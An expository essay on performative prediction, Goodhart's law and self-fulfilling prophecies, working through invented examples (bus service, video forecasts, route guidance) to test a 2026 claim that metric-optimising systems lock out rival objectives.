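# How metric-optimising systems reshape their environments and the objectives they are judged by

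## Measures, objectives and feedback: what the claim says

Many automated systems and institutions act to score well on a measure. A navigation app picks routes to cut travel times, a lender's credit model sorts applicants by how likely they are to repay, and a video site ranks clips to raise viewing time. These actions also change what is being measured. Drivers switch roads, borrowers pay interest rates based on the model's predictions, and viewers get used to what they see. A good score may then reflect the system's effect on its surroundings as much as its merit. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback under several names, including Goodhart's law, self-fulfilling prophecy and, most recently, performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is later tested on.

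Burr, Enzer and colleagues (2026) state a strong form of this worry in *Agentic Digital Twins*. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical thing, such as a factory, a heart or a road network, that is kept up to date by a stream of data. Their main example is route guidance for drivers. They write that the guidance system looks good because it has "shaped traffic patterns to validate its own metrics", and that nobody can justify other aims, such as predictable journeys or equity, within the framework it has created. They call this condition performative lock-in. They support the claim with conceptual argument and a small invented traffic model, and they list long-run field studies among the research still missing.

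On the weak reading, the claim is that a metric that leaves out equity does not reward it. This is true of anything a metric omits and requires no feedback. On the strong reading, the system changes the world until even someone who cares about equity, and who looks honestly at the available facts, sees little reason to favour it. For this to happen, the system's actions must change its surroundings, the change must improve the system's score or make its predictions match the outcome, and the same change must weaken the visible case for some other aim. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, a forecast may have no effect, or an effect that makes it wrong.

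### The terms

An imaginary bus company in a small town illustrates four terms. Its *metric*, the quantity managers use to score it, is tickets sold per bus journey. Its *objective*, what people want it to achieve, is that residents can get to work, school and the shops. Ticket sales capture only part of that. A *rival objective* is an aim that the metric leaves out or underweights, such as a ride home for cleaners who finish at eleven at night. The *environment* is everything the company acts on and draws data from, including the riders, the streets, the employers who set shift times and the local used-car market.

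A *local optimum* is a state that no small change improves, and a *global optimum* is the best possible state. The timetable is a local optimum if every small change to it, such as running a bus ten minutes earlier or cutting one stop, lowers ticket sales per journey. A network with twice as many buses might still sell more tickets per journey once people had given up their cars, but managers who try only small changes will never find out whether it would.

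A state is optimal only by some measure. Burr and colleagues describe lock-in as locally optimal but globally suboptimal by "different objectives or values", which conflates two situations. In the first, another network would sell more tickets and so score better on the company's own metric, and bolder experiments would reveal it. In the second, the present network already sells as many tickets as any network could, but the cleaners still walk home. No experiment scored on ticket sales would reveal that problem.

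A state is not bad merely because it supports itself. Burr and colleagues concede in a footnote that apparent lock-in might be a form of optimal steering if the metrics are sophisticated enough and evolve as conditions change. Below, *lock-in* means a state that keeps producing evidence in its own favour even though a better state exists. The existence of a better state always has to be proved separately.

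### Goodhart's law and self-confirmation

In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern then popularised it. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

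Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, the stand-in measure, collapse. They distinguish four variants:

- *Regressional*: whoever picks the highest scores also picks luck and measurement error, so the goal falls short of the score, as when a team drafts basketball players on height alone (the example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
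- *Extremal*: pressure on the metric pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, much as a wind gauge misreads winds beyond its design limits.
- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a planner builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind.
- *Adversarial*: other people with goals of their own exploit the metric, as in the (perhaps legendary) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

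El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from over-optimising a measure depends critically on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, particularly its tail, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm, which is more likely when the tail is long.

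In all of these cases, the goal has a value separate from the measure, and someone can check it. If a teacher alters grades, for example, a new exam will show that the pupils have learned no more than before.

Self-confirmation is a different failure, in which a system's effects on its environment make its own metric or predictions look right. Suppose the bus company cuts its evening service because few people use it. Some of the cleaners buy cars, others find day jobs, and evening ticket sales fall further. The ticket machines are accurate, and an auditor who asks residents whether they need a late bus hears few complaints. The metric still agrees with what the auditor can observe of the objective, because both have moved. Causal Goodhart is similar in that the intervention also changes the world, but the windmill planner soon finds out that the forecast was wrong, whereas the bus company's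 later ticket sales seem to support its decision. To see the loss, an auditor would have to compare the town with what it would have been had the buses kept running.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a proxy omits something a person values. The state of the world has *L* attributes, and the person's utility *U* rises with each. Resources are limited, and at the limit, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A machine receives a proxy utility that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*, and optimises it as far as possible.

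Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it slightly without penalty, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does include, and score higher, so the world would not have settled.

One illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is instead the sum of revenue and engagement quality alone, and the minimum for each attribute is set at zero for simplicity, the recommender ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others. Utility falls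 to about 14.1.

The six-point loss is bounded because the floors are bounded. The second theorem gives the condition under which losses can be unbounded. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to any given level or below it, provided that some missing attribute has a low enough floor. This holds exactly when, for every utility level, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns to each attribute, or rising costs, tend to produce this condition.

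The result assumes a fixed proxy and endless optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get better outcomes when they relax the model, either by having the machine hold the missing attributes constant or by letting the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. The second change also requires a machine that changes the world slowly and wastes nothing. But the person's utility function stays fixed throughout, and the person can see the state of the world and knows which attributes matter most in it. Replacing the proxy depends on that knowledge. The theorems therefore explain why a neglected aim gets worse, but not why people would come to think it unjustified. An older line of work in the social sciences is more help with that question.

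### From Morgenstern to MacKenzie

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reason, which was that a forecast published with authority changes what people do and so changes the outcome. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes choosing a railway station while Moriarty tries to guess it. Any prediction Holmes learns of gives him a reason to get off somewhere else. Similarly, if a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers fill it. The announcement is a *self-negating prediction*, one that becomes false because people act on it.

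The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The paper opens with a parable in which a sound bank fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and all withdraw their money at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that prompts behaviour which makes it come true. He called the result a "reign of error", since the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start.

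Merton's main subject was racial discrimination, and his trade-union example is the closest precedent for the present claim. White unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were shut out of unions and many other jobs went to work for employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists could then cite actual strikebreaking, which made equal admission look unwise. To test whether the exclusion or the strikebreaking came first, Merton pointed to industries where Black workers had since gained admission to unions, and where Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared. This is good evidence against the unionists' account, though much else about American labour also changed over those decades.

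Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrows the definition by requiring that at least some of the people involved fail to understand that their own belief helped to produce the facts. By this definition, a bus manager who knows that the cuts destroyed the evening demand is not a victim of a self-fulfilling prophecy, whatever the manager then does. Biggs also warns that such prophecies are hard to demonstrate empirically.

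In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, replied mathematically to Morgenstern's pessimism. They asked whether a published prediction can come true even though people react to it. If *p* is the prediction and *R*(*p*) is the outcome that follows its publication, both between 0 and 1, then a correct prediction is a fixed point, a value with *R*(*p*) = *p*. Because outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the difference *R*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* = 0 and at most 0 when *p* = 1. If *R* is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, the difference must therefore equal 0 for some *p* from 0 to 1, and that prediction comes true when published.

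Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when polls are good, so that a forecast share *p* produces a vote share of *R*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*. A forecast of 70% would then be wrong, because it would produce a vote of 42%, but a forecast of 50% would be correct.

The theorem establishes only that a correct prediction exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find the right number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole exchange economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that if the forecaster may randomise, an algorithm can efficiently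 learn calibrated predictions from observed outcomes alone, even where *R* jumps. Calibrated means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But he also proved that such predictions can account for none of the variation in outcomes and be as inaccurate as any alternative would have been. To someone who sees only the resulting data, the predictor seems to be an accurate observer with no influence.

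There may also be several fixed points. In Merton's parable, "the bank is sound" and "the bank will fail" would each come true if depositors believed it, so a record of correct predictions cannot show that depositors got the better outcome. Palacio-Vera argues that whether expectations fulfil or defeat themselves depends on how people respond to each other. Expectations defeat themselves among "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. They fulfil themselves among "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Hermit-like feedback works against lock-in, which is one reason to doubt that systems that influence their surroundings will generally be self-confirming.

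The sociologist Donald MacKenzie extended the idea from rumours to theories. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) he argued that economic models can make markets resemble them, because traders use the models to set prices. His best-known case is a formula for pricing options. He called this "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes. Biggs considers it a new name for Merton's concept. Burr and colleagues apply MacKenzie's term to digital twins whose measurements help to create what they measure.

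### How a rival objective loses its case

People may stop collecting evidence about what a measure leaves out. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose later data include only the loans its model led it to approve. An advocate for the refused applicants would need repayment records that don't exist. Burr and colleagues describe a city whose digital twin covers flood risk but not heat. Investment, building permits and insurance assessments then follow the flood maps, and together they seem to confirm that flooding was the hazard to model. The city can still collect the missing evidence by putting thermometers in flats, and the lender can do so by approving some doubtful applicants at random and seeing who repays.

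There may also be few people left who would benefit from the rival objective. Fybish and Susnjak describe a loop in which each round of decisions shrinks one population relative to another until, in the extreme case, it vanishes from the training data. Suppose a late bus would save each rider an hour a night, but the number of possible riders has dropped from 400 to 40 since the cuts. The total benefit has fallen by 90%, although each remaining rider would gain as much as before. These figures are correct, but a fair account would also have to include the 360 people who left, and they no longer appear in the company's data or plan their lives around its timetable.

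Finally, people's standards may have changed. Burr and colleagues conjecture, without evidence from actual residents, that citizens under an integrated traffic system would learn to think about mobility in its terms, such as flow scores and congestion credits, until other ideas of mobility became unthinkable. This is the hardest of these changes to judge. Better data will not settle the matter, because a survey would record the new standards. People also often change their minds for good reasons, such as discovering that they like something they had never tried. Anyone accusing the system of self-confirmation would have to show that its influence produced the change, and say whether the earlier or the later standard should decide if anything was lost.

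## The mathematics of a model that changes its own data

When a model starts to predict badly, the company using it will usually retrain it on newer data. If the model caused the data to change, the retrained model will change the data again, and it is not obvious where this process stops or whether the final model will be a good one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave computer scientists a way to state these problems exactly.

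### A map from models to data

Most machine learning theory assumes that data come from a source the model cannot affect. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed source with a *distribution map*, *D*, where *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once a model with settings θ is in use. The map covers any cause of the change. For example, a bank may charge more interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default, while other applicants may rearrange their finances to look safer. In the map's basic form, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed.

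An imaginary video service forecasts how many hours its subscribers will watch next week. For simplicity, it makes the same forecast, θ, for everyone, between 0 and 10. The higher the forecast, the more heavily the service promotes its shows and the more people watch, with average viewing of 2 + 0.5θ hours. Heavier promotion also draws everyone to the same few series, so viewing times differ less between subscribers, with a variance of 3 − 0.25θ.

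The company's metric is squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and actual viewing hours, averaged over subscribers. It equals the variance in viewing hours plus the squared gap between the forecast and the average hours. No single forecast can remove the variance from a given set of data, because subscribers watch different amounts.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Suppose the company begins with a forecast of 0. Subscribers watch 2 hours on average, so the best fit to the new data is 2. With a forecast of 2 they watch 3 hours, and with a forecast of 3 they watch 3.5. Each refit halves the remaining distance to 4. At a forecast of 4, subscribers watch 4 hours on average and refitting changes nothing. This forecast is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. It is a fixed point of the kind Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied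 in 1954.

Write Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) for the loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The *performative risk* of θ is Risk(θ, *D*(θ)), its loss on its own data, and a model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. For the video service,

performative risk = (3 − 0.25θ) + (2 − 0.5θ)².

This is lowest at 4.5 rather than 4.

| Forecast | Average viewing | Variance | Squared gap | Loss on its own data | Loss on the data produced by a forecast of 4 |
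|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 4.25 | 1.875 | 0.0625 | 1.9375 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 |

The forecast of 4.5 is too high by a quarter of an hour. It still has the lower loss, because the extra promotion makes subscribers more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the bias increases it.

The variance formula is invented, but yes-or-no outcomes produce the same incentive without it. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, a forecast of 62.5% is exactly right and stable. The optimal forecast is about 66.7%, although the coin will then come up heads only 63.3% of the time. Some exaggeration lowers the loss because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

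A company can check stability with the data it already has. It collects records while forecasting 4 and finds that 4 fits them best. To check optimality, it would also need to know what people would have done under every other forecast. Suppose a second service has a variance of 2 whatever the forecast. When both services forecast 4, their data have the same average and variance, and the records could be identical. Yet 4 is optimal only for the second service, so the company could not determine from such records whether 4 is optimal.

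This makes part of the worry about self-confirmation precise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data people see there give no reason to change the model. The calibrated predictors that Perdomo studied have the same weakness. For yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor calibrated against a class of alternative models is also stable with respect to that class. By the definition of lock-in used above, the video service is locked in at 4, but only slightly, since the best alternative would cut its loss by about 3%. That alternative is better only by the company's metric, and adopting it would require the company to issue a biased forecast and make its audience more uniform.

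The gap in performance between stable and optimal models can be far larger. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is strongly curved, every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* is how fast the loss can change with the data, ε is how strongly the model moves the data and γ is the curvature. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which this bound is useless and the stable model is the worst available. With convenient constants, their loss is half the squared forecast error minus half the squared outcome, so the deployer gains from outcomes far from zero. The forecast θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the outcome is always 0.75θ.

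Retraining treats the outcomes already collected as fixed, so the second part of the loss is the same for every candidate model and does not affect the choice. Starting from 1, the forecasts fall to 0.75, then 0.5625, and approach 0. The loss after deployment is −0.25θ², so it rises from −0.25 towards 0, its highest possible value. Each round improves the fit to the previous round's data but increases the loss after deployment. The bound places the stable and optimal models within 1.5 of each other, which is uninformative because they can be at most 1 apart.

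### Learning and steering

Suppose model φ is in use and the company is considering θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of θ into two parts:

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

The equation is true by definition, but it separates two ways to score well. The first term measures *learning*, how well θ fits present data. The bracket measures *steering*, the change in loss from moving the data. For a company considering a switch from 4 to 4.5, the learning term is 2.25, which is 0.25 worse than staying at 4, and the steering term is −0.3125. The switch therefore lowers the loss by 0.0625, entirely through steering.

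Routine retraining would undo this result. A company that refits after deploying 4.5 gets 4.25, then 4.125, and drifts back towards 4. To find the optimum, a company has to compare models on the data each produces. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, list randomised experiments, A/B tests (which give different users different versions) and explicit models of people's responses as ways to do this. No one has to intend manipulation. An analyst who tries 4 on half of the subscribers and 4.5 on the other half will find that 4.5 has the lower error, and may reasonably report that the forecasts have improved.

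How much a company can gain this way depends on how much it can change people's data. Hardt and colleagues call this ability *performative power*. Let *z*(*u*) be person *u*'s data now, and *z*(*u*, *f*) the data that person would have if the firm took action *f*. The average effect of an action is the expected distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*(*u*, *f*), averaged over everyone. The firm's performative power is the largest average effect of any action open to it.

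If the video service now forecasts 4 hours and we measure distance in hours watched, a forecast of 10 would raise average viewing from 4 hours to 7, so the service's power is at least 3 hours. If it can only choose forecasts between 3.5 and 4.5, the guaranteed minimum is a quarter of an hour. The definition therefore requires a stated list of actions and a measure of distance. Investigators can estimate power by experiment without knowing the firm's objective, because the definition doesn't depend on it. The definition also covers both good and bad changes, so a service that persuaded people to go to bed earlier would have performative power too.

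Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that only fits its existing data ends up with a loss at most 4*LP* above the optimum, where *P* is its performative power and *L* again measures how fast the loss changes with the data. A firm with little power therefore gains little from steering. In their models, a monopoly can have considerable power, especially when it can tailor decisions to each person. Competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce each firm's power to zero. If people instead pick a firm at random, the market approaches a stable point of the data a monopolist would face as the number of firms grows, whereas firms that collude choose an optimal point. These markets are stylised, but the results suggest that the same prediction methods will lead to more steering where users have no alternative.

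### When retraining settles

The video service's forecasts converged because the feedback was weak. The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues makes this general. Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can move. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The distance between the two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift cases to turn one set into the other.
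- *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum curvature. Plotted against the model's settings, the loss must form a bowl at least this steep, with one clear lowest point.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of that bowl can change when a data point moves by one unit.

In the proof, these effects multiply. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If this number is less than 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and repeated retraining makes them converge to the same model.

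For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. The video service has feedback of 0.5. Its changing variance raises the sensitivity slightly, but if everyone's distance from the average shrinks in proportion, the sensitivity is at most about 0.53, well below the limit.

Suppose instead that average viewing is 2 + 1.2θ, with constant variance and no cap on the forecast. Starting from 0, retraining gives 2, 4.4, 7.28 and 10.74, with each step 1.2 times as long as the one before. There is a stable point at −10, because 2 + 1.2 × (−10) = −10, but nobody can watch −10 hours of video, and forecasts that start anywhere else move away from it. If the company restores the cap of 10, retraining stops at 10. That forecast is formally stable because no permitted forecast fits better, even though people watch 14 hours on average.

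Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one condition does not hold. When the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, for instance, the best fit is always at one end of the permitted range, and even very weak feedback can make retraining move the model back and forth between the ends for ever. Sensitivity may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. Doctors often treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off, so a tiny change in a prediction can decide whether someone gets a drug. The distribution map then jumps, and no finite ε satisfies the condition.

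In the simplest example of such a jump, every outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable forecast exists. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual assumptions limiting a model's influence "patently false in practice". They show that for any distribution map, some random mixture of models is stable to any desired precision, and that a company can find one with few deployments. In the example above, a coin toss between a forecast of one half and one just below it is such a mixture. Half of the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, and no single forecast fits them noticeably better than the mixture does.

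Without randomisation, a stable model may be too hard to compute even when it certainly exists. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a small margin, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which researchers do not expect a fast method. This applies to the worst cases among models with many settings. With a single setting, as in the video service, simple algebra is enough to find a stable model.

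Companies also work with samples, so errors pass from one round to the next. With feedback of 0.5, an estimate that is 0.1 hours too high this week raises next week's viewing by 0.05 hours. The accumulated errors make the variance of the forecast about a third larger than it would be from one week's sampling alone. With feedback of 0.9 it is about five times as large, and a standard 95% confidence interval based on one week's data would contain the stable point only about 61% of the time. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which standard intervals are too narrow for this reason, and derives wider ones that account for the inherited error. One simulation involved a system that learns which language model should answer each question, and its choices determine the answers it later learns from.

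### Stable signals under strong feedback

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is the most serious reply to the fear that strong feedback makes retraining run away, or leaves a platform stuck with whatever it happened to promote first, as the convergence theorem might suggest. Hardt assumes that part of the average outcome does not depend on the model, and he calls this part the stable signal. For a video, it might be quality. If *s* is the signal and *b* is the strength of the feedback, a forecast of θ produces an average outcome of *s* + *b*θ. The video service had *s* = 2, with *b* = 0.5 at first and 1.2 in the version that ran away.

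The remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large forecasts. Statisticians normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it weakens the feedback. If the company adds δθ² to its squared error, the best fit becomes the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, and each new forecast is

(*s* + *b* × old forecast) / (1 + δ).

This converges whenever the size of *b* is less than 1 + δ, and the limit is *s*/(1 + δ − *b*). Starting from 0, with *b* = 1.2 and a penalty of δ = 1, the next forecasts are 1, 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and they then settle at 2.5.

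The resulting forecast is inaccurate. When the company forecasts 2.5 hours, people watch 5. Always forecasting 0 would give a smaller error, because people would then watch 2 hours. But Hardt proves that the limit preserves the direction of the signal. A service with many videos has one signal for each, and the limit multiplies every signal by the same number. If one video has a signal of 2 and another a signal of 1, their forecasts settle at 2.5 and 1.25, so a company that only needs to rank them gets the right order.

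A company that needs only the ranking can also rescale its forecasts to a standard overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. Hardt proves that this works for positive feedback of any strength, unless the first forecasts point in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. If clicks depend 90% on a video's position in the ranking and 10% on its quality, the ranking will still come to reflect quality. His bound implies that forecasts that start out unrelated to quality, at 90 degrees to it, come within 10 degrees of it after at most 24 rounds. In this model, the effect of an early accident in what a platform promotes should fade.

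The company can also calculate the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining, without waiting for convergence. The signal contributes equally to each forecast, so it cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the next, and the ratio of successive changes is *b*/(1 + δ). In the example, the forecast rises by 1 and then by 0.6. Multiplying 0.6 by 1 + δ = 2 gives *b* = 1.2, and substituting this into the update rule gives *s* = 2. The method works even when retraining without a penalty would diverge.

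The method works only if nothing else changes. If a cold spell raised the signal from 2 to 2.3 between the rounds, the forecast would rise by 1 and then by 0.75, and the company would wrongly conclude that the feedback was 1.5. Hardt himself notes that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when conditions vary over time.

Whether the ranking survives depends on a stronger assumption, that feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt proves that retraining still converges when feedback varies, but each item's forecast then tends to its own *s*/(1 + δ − *b*). Suppose a documentary has a signal of 2 and feedback of 0.2, while a sensational clip has a signal of 1 and feedback of 1.4 because promotion affects it more. With a penalty of 1, the documentary settles at about 1.11 and the clip at about 1.67, so the clip wrongly ranks first. Correcting the order takes a penalty above 1.6, and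 nobody could choose the right penalty without knowing how feedback differs between the items.

The theorem also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, though the model may make some kinds much rarer. It therefore doesn't apply to a lender that never sees how refused applicants would have repaid, or to a bus company that has cancelled its evening service, because their data would not contain the signal even if it existed.

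Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models, which predict text and increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. If 10% of the data in each round is new human writing and the rest comes from the latest model, the difference between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and add new text in the same proportions, the model still converges to human writing, but the total number of rounds needed grows about a thousandfold with each halving. A proof of eventual convergence may therefore do little to reassure people affected by the system in the meantime.

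### Signals nobody wants and aims outside the loss

The stable signal is whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model, and it may not be desirable. In viewing data, it might reflect quality or how hard people find it to stop watching. If employers discriminate against some borrowers, those borrowers will have more trouble repaying loans no matter which credit model a bank uses, and retrained models will learn that pattern accurately. The signal can also come to depend on the model. If years of heavy promotion change what subscribers enjoy, their new tastes become the signal that later models track.

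Adding a neglected aim to the loss may not help either. Suppose subscribers sleep worse the more they watch, and the video service, back at its original feedback of 0.5, adds the number of hours watched to its squared error. Retraining will still end at 4, because last week's hours are the same whichever forecast the company now fits to them, so the new term cannot affect the choice. The forecast with the lowest loss after deployment does change, from 4.5 to 3.5, where people watch 3.75 hours instead of 4.25. To act on its concern for sleep, the company would have to take into account how its forecast affects viewing when choosing it.

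Many institutions use predictions because they want to change the outcomes being predicted. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts in the United States that predict which students may not graduate, so that teachers can help them. If the help worked for every student the model had marked as likely to drop out, those predictions would all be wrong, and a metric based on accuracy alone would rate the model a failure even though the programme had succeeded.

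## Route guidance: the example from which the claim is drawn

Burr and colleagues develop their idea of lock-in through a small traffic model with a single setting, θ, for how aggressively a navigation app reroutes drivers. At θ = 0, drivers keep to their usual routes, and journey times cluster around a predictable average. At θ = 1, the app sends each driver wherever the journey looks shortest. The average falls, but the variance rises steeply, because some drivers find fast new routes while others get stuck in congestion caused by the mass rerouting. A social cost that rises with both the average and the variance is lowest at about θ = 0.3. Burr and colleagues call this setting performatively stable and conclude that it locks out other aims.

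### A cost that already counts predictability

Suppose, using invented formulas with the same shape, that the average journey takes 30 − 6θ minutes with a variance of 4 + 10θ², and that the cost is the average plus *w* times the variance, where *w* is the weight on predictability. The cost is lowest at θ = 0.3/*w*, or at θ = 1 if *w* is below 0.3. A planner with a weight of 1 chooses 0.3, one with a weight of 2 chooses 0.15, and one who cares only about the average chooses 1. All three can read their answers off the same two curves, so the model contains everything an advocate of predictability needs to make a case.

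Equity is a weaker example. Burr and colleagues treat low variance as a sign of fairer journeys, but variance is the same whether delays move around the city or always fall on one district. The metric doesn't record who is late, and that would be true even if the app had no effect on traffic.

The word "stable" causes a separate problem. A setting is performatively optimal if it has the lowest cost on the traffic it produces. A test of stability instead uses one fixed set of records, whose average and variance are the same for every setting being compared. The cost is therefore also the same, so every setting, including 0 and 1, counts as stable. Stability in this sense gives no reason to expect a city to get stuck at 0.3. Retraining would not take it there either, since Burr and colleagues stipulate that the app's rules are fixed.

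Their conclusion needs a further premise, that people judge the alternatives only by the data and metric of the system in use. If so, the danger is real. Suppose an analyst replays yesterday's records, in which a side street was clear, to work out how long each driver would have taken on it. Every diversion looks good, because the recorded speeds don't drop when the analyst adds cars. But this premise is about the people who audit the app, and someone would have to establish it for each city. The concession that apparent lock-in may be good steering, if the metrics are rich enough and can change, fits the toy model well, because its metric already covers two aims and a planner can change the weights.

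### The Traffic Governor

The premise is more plausible for the "Traffic Governor" that Burr and colleagues imagine next, a single system that controls signals, congestion charges and lane directions as well as routes. They argue that it would define what counts as mobility and become locked in at four levels. At the technical level, engineers would build signals and sensors around its categories. At the material level, the city would lay out roads and parking to suit its targets. At the cognitive level, residents would learn to think in terms of its scores, and at the social level, other ideas of mobility would drop out of public debate.

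The technical and material levels mostly concern the cost of changing course. A council may know that its road layout is a mistake but be unable to afford another. The rival objective is then expensive but still easy to justify. Only changes at the cognitive and social levels, which remain conjecture, would weaken the justification. Burr and colleagues cite Singapore's electronic tolls, which change to shape traffic flows, as a precedent. The tolls show that an authority can steer drivers, but they don't show that Singaporeans have lost the ability to argue for buses or bicycles.

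The Governor picks the setting that scores best on the traffic that setting will create, which is also the definition of a performative optimum. Because it compares settings by their effects, it would be less likely than an ordinary app to miss a state that is better by its own metric. The risk is in what the metric omits. For example, if the city scores the Governor on vehicle throughput, the score leaves out people who would cycle on a calmer road.

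### Forecasts that drivers prove wrong

Route guidance is an awkward example of self-confirmation, because its forecasts tend to be self-negating. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) use a game with two identical roads, where a journey takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road. Suppose that yesterday 30 of 50 drivers took road A, which took 68 minutes, and 20 took road B, which took 52. If an app forecasts 52 minutes for B and 15 drivers switch to it, B will have 35 drivers and take 76 minutes. The error will then be visible in the app's own records. A forecast of 60 minutes for both roads can come true, because with 25 drivers on each, nobody gains by switching.

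In the main experiment, 50 AI agents running on the same small GPT model chose a road each day. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a warning that many drivers were likely to switch to that road. The warning made its own prediction false, because about 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road, and the average journey rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from about 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

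A bad state can evidently persist without any evidence in its favour. The message named the emptier road every morning, but the agents still avoided that road. After 30 rounds, the researchers replaced the message with plain travel times. The crowd first moved together to the other road, but within a few rounds journeys were averaging 67 to 74 minutes. The effect also depended on the type of driver. Agents built on Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction without settling on one road, and groups of human players stayed near an even split.

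Mixed groups are more worrying for equity. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. A city that looked only at the overall average of 71 minutes would see an improvement on 95 minutes and miss the gap between agents and people.

### Several services on the same roads

Even with accurate forecasts, journeys can take longer on average than they need to. Suppose a ring road always takes 60 minutes, while a tunnel takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The tunnel is quicker until everyone is in it, so drivers who choose for themselves all end up there and take 60 minutes. A single service that guided every driver could send half through the tunnel in 30 minutes and half around the ring in 60. The average would be 45 minutes, and nobody would be worse off.

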